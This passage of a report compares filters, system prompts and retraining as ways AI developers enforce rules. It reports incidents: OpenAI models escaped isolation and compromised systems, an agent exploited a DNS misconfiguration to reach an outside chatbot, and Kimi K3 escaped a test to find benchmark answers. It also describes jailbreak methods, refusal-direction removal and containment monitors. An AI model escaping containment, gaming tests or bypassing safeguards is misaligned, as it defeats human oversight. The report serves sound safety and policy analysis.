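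These thresholds are easier to write than to apply. A test can sometimes show that a model has not crossed one, but a high score doesn't prove that it has, because answering exam questions about viruses is different from making a virus. OpenAI has therefore treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that they had. Anthropic also found its thresholds less clear than it had expected, according to a summary in MarketNews' *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

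### Which parts does the law require?

The frameworks began as voluntary promises, and Anthropic (2026) still calls its policy a "voluntary framework". But California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and the EU's Code of Practice requires one from the companies that sign. Companies still largely choose what goes in them. Under the Code, CSET explains, providers decide how much risk is acceptable, but they must define measurable risk tiers in advance so that they can't relax their standards just before a release.

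OpenAI has responded by keeping two documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published on May 28, covers the legal duties in California and the EU. Its older *Preparedness Framework* also covers practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic likewise has a separate compliance document for California. The split probably matters for enforcement, because California could penalise OpenAI for ignoring the framework it published to comply with SB 53, but it is less clear that the state could do so for a broken promise in the *Preparedness Framework*.

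Companies had safety frameworks before legislators required them, so their safeguards seem to have influenced the laws more than the reverse. Anthropic credits its own policy with influencing SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, according to MarketNews.

One likely exception is OpenAI's treatment of persuasion, which it dropped from the risks tracked in its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. The EU's Code then listed harmful manipulation among four risks that every signatory must assess, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers exactly those four. The Code is the obvious explanation, but there is little sign that this changed a model. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand, which would put the safeguard in the wrapper.

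### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main levels, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the model's risks. For a Critical model, OpenAI must also have sufficient safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, which the company's leaders can accept or reject, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions.

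That standard specifies a result. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is closer to a checklist, because before deployment a model past the threshold needs the company's "ASL-3 Required Safeguards" (ASL stands for AI Safety Level) and a follow-up assessment. But the central requirement for deployment is that the defences withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and Anthropic can choose how to achieve this. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework requires a "safety case", a reasoned argument that the safeguards are adequate, and a governance body at the company must approve that case.

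The table combines the frameworks with the safeguards that the companies have described for particular models.

| Layer | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | No general requirement | No general requirement | No general requirement |
| Weights | Training to refuse, alongside other defences | Training to refuse or to avoid dangerous detail | Safety post-training, as one option |
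| Filter | Classifiers that check questions and answers as they pass | A topic classifier, then a reasoning model that judges what it flags | Monitoring and detection of attempts to get round safeguards, as options |
| Access control | Exemptions for vetted users; some models only for verified organisations | Account bans; vetted programmes for cyber defence and life sciences | Account moderation and user verification, as options |
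| Condition for release | Required safeguards in place | Risks "sufficiently minimized" | Approved safety case |

All three companies also commit to protecting the weights against theft. This doesn't change how the model behaves, but a thief could run the model without the company's filters, so a company that relies on filters has to keep the weights secret.

A framework can still indirectly push a developer towards retraining. OpenAI's documents, like the EU's Code, tie the safeguards to how a company releases its model, so a filter may be enough for a closed model but not for an open-weight one.

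Anthropic has also become more cautious about what it promises to do alone. MarketNews reports that version 3.0 of its safety framework separates the company's own commitments from its recommendations, after Anthropic concluded that a single company could hardly meet the requirements for the highest safety levels.

### Anthropic's filters against biological weapons

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, though it had not established this.

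The main new safeguard for users was a set of filters that Anthropic's researchers had described that January in *Constitutional Classifiers*. To build one, they write a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what is and isn't allowed. It allows recipes with mustard, for example, but not recipes for mustard gas. A language model then writes many example questions and answers, both allowed and disallowed. It translates some and rewrites others in the style of known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions.

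The researchers use these examples to train an input classifier, which checks the question, and an output classifier, which checks the answer as Claude writes it. The output classifier continually estimates whether the whole answer will be harmful, so it can stop the answer partway. DeepSeek and Qwen cut off political answers in much the same way.

The researchers tried 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and adding the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic had already trained this model to refuse harmful requests, so the 86% measures how often the prompts defeated training alone. The rate for real attackers could differ, since the researchers chose prompts meant to be difficult.

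This version raised refusals on a sample of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computing. An earlier prototype was much harder to break but refused far too many harmless questions.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version with eight levels. To pass each level, participants had to get the model to answer a forbidden question about chemical weapons. Four of the 339 participants passed all eight levels, and one of them used a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on every question.

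In January 2026, Anthropic described a successor classifier that addresses two kinds of attack in particular. In one, the user splits a harmful request into harmless-looking fragments, such as pieces of code, and has the model reassemble it. In the other, the user gets the model to disguise its answer, for instance by using innocent names for dangerous chemicals. A disguised answer may look harmless on its own, so the new classifier evaluates the question and answer together.

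Checking every conversation this thoroughly would take a lot of computation, so the new system starts with a test that takes very little. This test, called a probe, looks for suspicious patterns in the numbers Claude computes internally. Only conversations the probe flags go to the stronger classifier. Anthropic put the added computation at about 1% and wrong refusals at 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In 1,700 hours of attacks, its testers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak.

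The probe is an unusual filter because it reads Claude's internal state, but it doesn't change the weights.

### OpenAI's equivalent

OpenAI first treated a product as High in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for users. Like Anthropic, OpenAI did this as a precaution, without definite evidence that a beginner could use the product to make a weapon.

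OpenAI's filtering also has two steps. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology. If it does, a reasoning model compares the text with a list of permitted and prohibited kinds of help and can block the answer. OpenAI also trains its models not to give dangerous detail and bans accounts that keep trying to obtain it.

Before that release, OpenAI had tested a similar monitor on its models o3 and o4-mini. Testers spent about 1,000 hours collecting unsafe conversations about biology, and in a simulation the monitor blocked 98.7% of them. OpenAI acknowledged that the simulation did not account for users who reword a blocked request and try again. The figure is also not comparable with Anthropic's 4.4%, because each company wrote its own test.

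OpenAI later extended this approach to hacking. In December 2025 it said it would plan as though each new model could pose a High risk, according to Coulton's *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (2025). It promised to train models to respond safely to harmful requests and to build a "layered safety stack".

The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports that, by November 2026, OpenAI's own employees were subject to the same kind of filters against biological and cyber misuse as the public. After release, the company also uses AI agents and human reviewers to look for misuse spread across several accounts, which a filter that checks one conversation at a time would miss. Two programmes, Daybreak for cyber defence and Rosalind for life sciences, give approved specialists more capable help than the public receives.

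### When developers removed dangerous training data

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models called gpt-oss. OpenAI had filtered harmful material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, especially hazardous biology, out of their pretraining data.

OpenAI then tried to undo its own precautions by retraining the larger model to be as good as possible at dangerous biology and hacking, as it assumed an attacker with money and skill would do. The retrained model still fell short of the High threshold in both areas.

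This is a sensible way to apply a framework to open weights, because the developer has to consider what others could turn the model into. But the test measures the finished model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the filtered data. Perhaps gpt-oss stayed below the threshold mainly because it was less capable in general. The framework may not explain the filtering either, since OpenAI reused filters it had built for GPT-4o, a closed model, and so already had reasons to clean its data before this release.

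Moonshot published a more informative comparison in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its launch post describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the model got better at breaking into software as that training grew, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced the skill to security-related text in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and to a set of security tasks in reinforcement learning, where the model practises and is rewarded for success.

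Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general programming tasks. It then tested the result on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these results from Moonshot's test:

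| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

As far as Moonshot has disclosed, the two versions of K3.1 Pro differ only in the removed data, which makes them useful to compare. Removing the data doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. The version available for download is still far better at hacking than K3.

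The likely reason is that breaking software takes many of the same skills as writing and repairing it. Moonshot wanted to keep those skills because programming is one of the model's selling points. K3.1 Pro also builds on K3, so it presumably keeps whatever K3 had learned about security before this extra training.

There is no record of a law or regulator ordering the removal. Reuters' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) connects it with growing fear of AI-powered cyberattacks. Moonshot was also under some pressure itself, since the White House had accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips, and K3 drew scrutiny in August for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers. The planned release of the weights is a better explanation than either episode for why Moonshot chose to change the training data, since a filter on its API would not have been enough.

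Moonshot says open weights should not extend the absolute frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Under this principle, the level of hacking ability Moonshot considers acceptable in an open model rises whenever American companies release a better closed model, regardless of how much damage that ability could do.

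The claim that open models lag has some independent support. The UK's AI Security Institute earlier put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The institute still warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

### Containing models before release

Filters on public products don't prevent harm from a model the company is still testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their isolation during internal cybersecurity evaluations and compromised parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models had reduced safeguards so that the company could test the full extent of the danger. 日本時事新聞 reports that the models got out through an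 internal service for fetching software components, which they also used as a message board.

Around the same time, OpenAI found early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 18, gives both developments as reasons for stronger safeguards. The company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the extra computing for the new monitoring at about 20%.

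On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had met the Critical threshold. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development at this level, which gave OpenAI a formal reason to restrict the research systems. Because the breach came first, it is impossible to say how much OpenAI would have changed in response to the threshold alone.

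One part of the new arrangements soon failed. On September 20, an agent training on a search task found a misconfiguration in the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the task ran for about another two and a half hours until staff stopped it. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent layers of blocking.

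OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, sets out the resulting system in three stages.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment with no internet | Containment and monitoring |
| Use by staff | The internet, internal messages and OpenAI's source code | Training, filters and monitoring |
| Public release | Whatever users and their software allow | Training, filters and investigation afterwards |

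During research, OpenAI now places three barriers around a model: a sandbox that limits what it may do, a virtual machine that separates its work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary that cuts the cluster off from the internet. Teams of the company's strongest models continually try to break through these barriers. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system stops the job automatically and alerts security staff.

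A central system called Control Room can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if researchers forgot to build a stop function into their programs. The 35 seconds can't be compared directly with the hours lost in September, because those hours included the time people needed to work out what was happening.

These measures are a wrapper that limits what the model can reach rather than what users can ask. OpenAI says it relies on this wrapper because training alone can't yet be trusted to prevent harm, especially in a model that hasn't finished its safety training. Research can also involve larger experiments than any customer runs. 日本時事新聞 mentions 10,000 agents that worked together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

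OpenAI relies more on a model's weights as release approaches. Before employees can use the model outside the isolated environment, it has to pass tests of whether it tries to bypass security restrictions. If it fails, OpenAI could train it further or narrow its permissions.

OpenAI also argues, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28), that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats a full safety case, like those used in aviation, as a goal. A developer that couldn't justify a run would have to change or stop it, which could affect the weights in a way that a release threshold does not.

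### The Model Spec

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI also reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. No threshold or legal order prompted the change. OpenAI made it because, according to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models now take more consequential actions and will face situations that their instructions don't cover.

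The Spec is mainly a target for training, unlike a system prompt. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them. The revision adds guidance on using earlier conversations and stored memories to understand what a person wants, and removes much of the detailed advice on style. If the training works, it should change the model's disposition across many subjects, whereas a misuse filter changes what users see on a few.

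OpenAI's current models do not fully reflect the new Spec, and the company is still exploring training methods that would help them absorb its principles, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). OpenAI has changed the document, but the matching change to the models' weights is still planned.

The US procurement order may have given OpenAI a small extra incentive, since it lets vendors disclose specifications as one way of being transparent. But the order didn't require these five values, and OpenAI presents them as part of its own alignment research.

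It is uncertain how different the resulting models will be. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions line by line and found them "philosophically and practically similar". His main complaint is that many of the new examples have an answer that is obvious for several reasons. A model trained on such examples may learn little about what to do when the values conflict.

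## Why do developers so often choose filters over retraining?

A developer can usually change a filter within days or weeks, limit it to one country, and remove it later. Retraining takes longer and can alter answers that have nothing to do with the rule. Filters cost money to run and block some harmless requests, but they have become much cheaper. These advantages depend on the developer running the model, and most of them disappear when people download the weights.

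The table compares the layers for a typical closed model. The times are rough.

| | System prompt | Filter | Access control | Post-training | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to change | Hours | Minutes for a word list, weeks for a trained classifier | Hours or days | Weeks or more | Months, with a new model |
| Main cost | Very little | A check on every query | Lost users, identity checks | Training and testing | A new training run |
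| How to undo it | Delete the line | Switch it off | Reopen access | Restore older weights | Train again |
| Precision | Depends on how well the model follows the line | Good for names, poorer where purpose matters | Low | Can reach tone and judgement, but may affect other subjects | Low |
| Different rules by country | Easy | Easy | Easy | Needs another version of the model | Needs another model |
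| Evidence for a regulator | The text of the instruction | Logs of blocked messages | Logs of refused users | Test results | Records of removed data |
| Wrong refusals | Some | Sometimes many, but adjustable | Everyone in the excluded group | Some, and hard to adjust | Few, but the model may lack useful knowledge |

### Speed and side effects

OpenAI once changed both a system prompt and a model's weights to address the same fault. On Friday, April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and encourage their anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company edited the system prompt late on Sunday, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous weights, which took about 24 hours.

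Restoring the older version was the easiest kind of change to the weights, because that version already existed. A new version needs post-training and testing, and the faulty update had gone through both. The update combined changes that had each looked beneficial, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the reward signal that had limited flattery, and its standard tests missed the problem. A developer that retrains a model to satisfy a legal rule takes a similar risk.

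On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government placed export controls on both. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not check nationality. Working with the government, it then trained a filter, a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

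Anthropic also had a commercial reason to leave the weights unchanged. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and selected organisations use Mythos 5 to defend software. If Anthropic had removed the hacking skills from the shared weights, those defenders would have lost them too.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. By August, the company had rewritten the filter's rules and retrained it, which cut diverted biology requests by about 85%. This is only indirect evidence about why companies avoid retraining the main model, because Anthropic was comparing a crude filter with a better one.

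### Filters that read the written rule

Even a filter can take weeks to change if the developer has to train it. Older classifiers learn from thousands of examples labelled "safe" or "unsafe", without being given the rule behind the labels, so a new rule requires new examples and more training.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a filter that avoids this. The developer gives it a written policy and the message to check, and the filter reasons about how the policy applies before reaching a verdict. The developer can change the rule by editing the policy. In Clara Lindqvist's case, one added sentence could tell the filter to block any claim that she has a conviction but allow her clinic's address.

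OpenAI uses an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, and says it can update a policy there faster than it could retrain a classifier. The company often launches a model under a strict policy and relaxes the policy as it learns more about the risks. Retraining the main model for each adjustment would be impractical.

This flexibility takes computing power. In some launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of OpenAI's total computing for the product. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. *LPG* (2026), which proposes a faster filter of this kind, notes that the filter has to find the clause that applies in what may be a long policy, and that writing out its reasoning every time takes a lot of computing.

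A developer could put the same policy in the system prompt and save the cost of a filter. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches on a tool-using AI agent with rules such as a $500 limit on transfers. Some requests were attempts to make the agent break a rule, and others were legitimate.

| Set-up | Rule broken | Legitimate request refused or blocked |
|---|---|---|
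| Agent without the policy | 98.5% | 0% |
| Policy in the agent's prompt | 14.8% | 8.8% |
| Separate trained filter | 8.2% | 7.5% |

The prompt prevented most violations, which may be enough for a minor rule. The filter did better on both measures but took much longer to set up because it needed ten rounds of training.

### Running costs and wrong refusals

A filter runs on every query, whereas a trained refusal costs almost nothing extra after training. Checking every conversation with a second, equally capable model could double the cost of the service, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). The Google DeepMind researchers tested probes like the one Anthropic uses, which reuse numbers the main model has already computed. Their best probes performed about as well as a language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using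 a probe and consulting a language model only when the probe was uncertain produced fewer errors than using the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of its cost.

*Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that Anthropic's newer classifier also needed 50% more computing until the company put a check that uses little computing in front of it.

Google DeepMind has a reason besides cost to monitor requests. Kramár and colleagues say that current methods of training models to refuse are not robust enough. But their probes did not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence, so a filter is not necessarily harder to defeat than training.

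Probes also lose some of a filter's flexibility. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built one for a model made by their company, Reflection AI. With one additional processor, it slowed the service by only 0.6%. It caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a language model that read the text caught 72.7%. But the probe works on one model's internal numbers and was trained on examples labelled under one policy. A new model, or a substantially different policy, would probably require a new probe.

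Developers can adjust how often a filter blocks harmless requests. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, to leave a margin for error. After the June order it accepted more wrong blocks in ordinary programming work, and in August it reduced them in biology. Post-training has no comparable setting, so a developer that finds its model too cautious has to retrain it and check what else has changed.

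### Different countries and proof of compliance

Developers can vary a filter or system prompt by country without changing the model. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes adapting one global model to local languages, laws and customs. If a law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, OpenAI promises that each affected answer will tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. That promise is easier to keep with a filter, because it can record what it removed. A model trained to avoid a subject may leave it out without producing any signal that the product could use to notify the user.

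Developers may still train some country differences into the weights. eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* reports that OpenAI is using post-training to make a version for the United Arab Emirates, with the local dialect and content restrictions to fit Emirati law. Dialect is hard to add with a filter, and a partner as large as the Emirati technology group G42 may justify the cost of a separate version. To handle most countries' rules this way, a developer would have to maintain many versions or give everyone the strictest one. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) warns that an underlying model that refuses political criticism may suppress speech in every product that uses it.

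Filters also make compliance easier to document. A company can show an inspector the rule, the date it took effect and the messages it blocked, whereas evidence about weights consists mostly of test results. In its February 2026 agreement with the US Department of War, OpenAI kept its models in the cloud so that it could run and update classifiers. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says this lets the company verify independently that nobody crosses its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI is checking on a customer in this case, but a regulator could use the same kind of records to check on OpenAI. The records would omit whatever the filter missed, and they would not help a company pass China's test of raw output.

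### A simple cost model

Some of these considerations fit into one formula:

cost = mF + Nv + RfL

Here m is the number of rule changes in a year, and F is the cost of each change. N is the number of queries, and v is the running cost per query. R is the number of forbidden requests, f is the share that gets through, and L is the loss from each one that gets through.

Suppose the rules change four times a year, users send 1 billion queries, 10,000 of them are forbidden and each failure costs $1,000. These figures and those in the table are invented.

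| | Filter | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Rule changes (mF) | 4 × $50,000 = $200,000 | 4 × $500,000 = $2 million |
| Running cost (Nv) | 1 billion × $0.0001 = $100,000 | $0 |
| Losses (RfL) | 10,000 × 0.02 × $1,000 = $200,000 | 10,000 × 0.05 × $1,000 = $500,000 |
| Total | $0.5 million | $2.5 million |

The filter costs a fifth as much as retraining, mainly because each change to it is cheaper. It would remain cheaper until its running cost reached $0.0021 per query, 21 times the assumed figure. A second large model checking every message might cost that much, but a probe would not.

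If people download the weights without the filter, f becomes 1. The losses rise to $10 million, bringing the filter's total cost to $10.3 million, while fine-tuning still costs $2.5 million if nobody trains the refusals away. With these figures, fine-tuning becomes cheaper once about 20% of forbidden requests move to a downloaded copy.

Using both layers makes more financial sense when each failure costs more. Suppose the developer trains the model once and uses the filter for the four rule changes. If the two layers fail independently, only 0.1% of forbidden requests get through both. At $1,000 per failure, using both costs $0.81 million, more than the filter alone. At $10,000 per failure, using both costs $0.9 million, while the filter alone costs $2.3 million. This may help explain why companies both train and filter against biological weapons but often only filter against lesser harms.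 In practice the failures would overlap, because a cleverly disguised request may get past both layers.

The formula leaves out wrong refusals, which can change the result. Anthropic measured a wrong refusal rate of 0.05% for its newer classifiers. At that rate, a filter would wrongly block 500,000 of 1 billion queries. If each wrong refusal costs $1, the filter's total cost doubles to $1 million. At the 0.38% rate of Anthropic's first version, the total would be $4.3 million, more than the cost of fine-tuning, although fine-tuning would also cause some wrong refusals.

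The formula also assumes that the developer bears the loss. If other people bear all of it, L is zero for the developer, who then pays only $0.3 million for the filter or $2 million for fine-tuning, whether or not anyone downloads the weights. The filter looks cheaper than fine-tuning even when it protects nobody, and doing nothing costs less than either. Fines and lawsuits matter in this model because they move some of the loss back to the developer.

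### The case for safeguards outside the model

Cost aside, many rules may belong outside the weights. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued this in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology in March 2024. One of their examples is phishing, in which criminals send emails that lure people to fraudulent websites. The email may contain only an urgent deadline and a link. The harm is on the website, which the model never receives, so a model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would also have to refuse ordinary marketing emails.

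Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse should mostly be where the harm happens, such as in email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. They also think a company can judge an account with hundreds of queries more reliably than a model can judge a single request. They make exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as child sexual abuse material, and for memorised copyrighted text.

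The argument supports some outer layers better than others. An output filter that receives only the phishing email has no more information about the website than the model does, but age checks, account histories and programmes for verified professionals add context. Lindqvist's complaint also depends on outside facts. No one can tell from the sentence "Lindqvist was convicted of fraud" alone that it is false, but the employee handling her complaint has the court's certificate and can write a rule based on it.

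Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their essay that information about pathogens was already online and that the hard part was the laboratory work. That argument is now dated, because Anthropic reports that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user significant help. Their point about context still applies, since some vaccine researchers have to grow the same pathogens an attacker would.

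Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it, and that neither should be ruled out. His view is closer than the original essay's to what developers do, and that essay's exceptions already allow for part of it.

### When the developer controls no wrapper

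Outer layers are hardest to rely on when a model's weights are open. An email scanner works regardless of which model wrote the message, but the developer can no longer enforce its own wrapper around the model. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor recognised that developers of closed models have an advantage because they can monitor queries, but still considered the added risk from open models low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities. Alfano and colleagues describe a general increase in cyberattacks in October 2026, which they attribute to AI models with strong hacking skills.

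Moonshot's decision to remove hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training fits the cost model. The removal only partly worked, so defences such as faster software repairs are still needed.

In other cases, someone other than the developer controls the wrapper. A bank may run an open-weight model on its own servers, or a cloud company may offer one to thousands of customers. Narayanan and Kapoor propose that anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, should have to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. That would give the duty to those who can carry it out. Hosts could use a free filter such as gpt-oss-safeguard. The proposal would do little about a person who runs a model privately on a home computer.

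A developer can also refuse to give up control of the filters and other software around its model. OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War excludes "edge devices", which run the model themselves instead of connecting to OpenAI's cloud, partly because they could make autonomous weapons possible. China's national standard allows such devices but requires them to have a security module, which helps only if the owner can't remove it.

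## When the weights do change, how deep does the change go?

Training a model to refuse usually leaves its knowledge in place, and so do most methods of unlearning. Further training can bring that knowledge back, sometimes with examples unrelated to the forbidden subject. Leaving material out of pretraining goes deeper because the model never learns it. But this works better for knowledge than for behaviour, and it fails when someone supplies the missing information in the prompt.

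Suppose a model no longer links Clara Lindqvist with fraud in any answer. The link is *hidden* if the weights still contain it but the model doesn't express it. It is *removed* if the weights are what they would have been if nobody had accused her. In both cases the model answers ordinary questions identically, so a regulator who only asks questions can't tell whether the link is hidden or removed.

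### What refusal training leaves in place

Refusal training pairs forbidden requests with suitable refusals, or rewards the model for refusing. Neither method requires the model to lose the information it would need to answer fully.

Two findings from 2024 showed how small the change can be. Qi and colleagues found that safety training mainly altered the first few words of an answer. Later in the answer, the model's word choices reverted towards what they had been before the training, as *SafeThinker* (2026) describes. Arditi and colleagues found that refusal depended on a single direction in the numbers a model computes while processing a request. Models largely stopped refusing when that direction was removed.

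*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) explains the first finding by the fact that language models learn to continue a text consistently with what is already there. Once an answer has opened with a refusal, the rest follows from the opening, so training needs to change little after that point.

Newer work mostly supports this picture and adds detail. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) summarises research showing that 50 attention heads, small components that relate words to one another, control safety behaviour in Llama models. Another study it cites traced more than 90% of the effect to about 5% of a model's neurons. But the single direction now looks too simple, because models can represent "this request is harmful" separately from "refuse this request". A model may therefore represent a request as harmful without refusing it.

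In October 2026, *ShallowDefend* still described the safety training of current models as shallow, although it relied on the 2024 research. Its method trains a model to assess the request before deciding how to answer. The effect of training then spread across the whole assessment, peaked around the decision and faded afterwards. Shallowness therefore seems to result from the usual training methods rather than a fixed limit of language models. All these measurements require access to a model's internals, so outsiders can't repeat them on closed models such as Claude.

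Refusals can also weaken when nobody is trying to remove them. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that after training on harmless reasoning tasks, language models can reason themselves out of their safety training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internals, cites the argument that safety training often acts as a "wrapper" that suppresses abilities without removing them. Here, "wrapper" means a thin change inside the weights, not the filters and prompts around the model.

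### Facts that Chinese models still hold

Political restrictions are a good test of what refusal training leaves behind, because the withheld facts are public and can be checked. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studied two of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models. The researchers generated 960 questions on 12 sensitive subjects, selected those that one of the models answered least accurately, and used 90 for the main test. For these 90, they compiled more than 1,500 facts from an uncensored OpenAI model's answers and had a Google model verify them.

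The researchers asked each question ten times and pooled the answers. The smaller Qwen model produced 26% of the facts. After they trained it on general examples of honesty, it produced 73%. None of the examples were about the sensitive subjects, so they couldn't have taught the model these facts, and the weights must already have contained them.

Honesty examples written by the Chinese models themselves generally worked better than those written by a Western model, which suggests that the gains didn't depend on the Western model passing on its knowledge. Even training on an ordinary set of chat examples made answers more truthful, perhaps because it undid some of the censorship training.

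The Qwen models could also often recognise their own falsehoods. When asked to judge an answer as if another model had written it, they did nearly as well as the uncensored model. Methods that required no retraining also drew more facts out of three much larger models, DeepSeek-R1, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B.

The researchers preferred questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully, which favours subjects the models know about, so the 73% is not an estimate of how much Chinese models know about politics in general. No method eliminated false answers and, as Pan and Xu suggested, some missing facts may never have been in the training text.

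### A test for hidden knowledge

Unlearning is meant to go further than refusal training. Typically, the developer trains the model to become worse at predicting a set of unwanted texts while preserving its performance on a set it should retain. A well-known variant, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), instead scrambles the internal signals that the unwanted texts produce.

Some methods called unlearning don't change the weights. *K-Bench* (2026) describes a family of them that intervene only while the model is running. One such method, in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026), lowered a model's score on hazardous hacking knowledge from 43.1% to 26.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The weights were unchanged, so a low score can't show that the knowledge is gone.

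Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, θ the model's weights after training, and U the unlearning method. The method has fully removed the answer if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here I is mutual information, a measure of how much information one thing carries about another. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, the weights after successful unlearning would not be predictably different.

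Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger devised a practical test. For example, a developer might make a model unlearn unrelated accusations against 500 people, including Lindqvist. A tester then retrains the model on 400 of the accusations, none of which mentions Lindqvist, and asks about the other 100 people. If the model repeats the accusation against Lindqvist, it can't have learned the accusation from the retraining. The accusation must have been in the weights all along, and retraining only undid the model's tendency to withhold it.

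The researchers applied the test mainly to Meta's Llama 3 8B, with three unlearning methods, including RMU. The model had to unlearn the years of 20th-century events, knowledge from standard exams, or hazardous knowledge. In each case they retrained it on four fifths of the questions and tested it on the rest. They measured success with this ratio:

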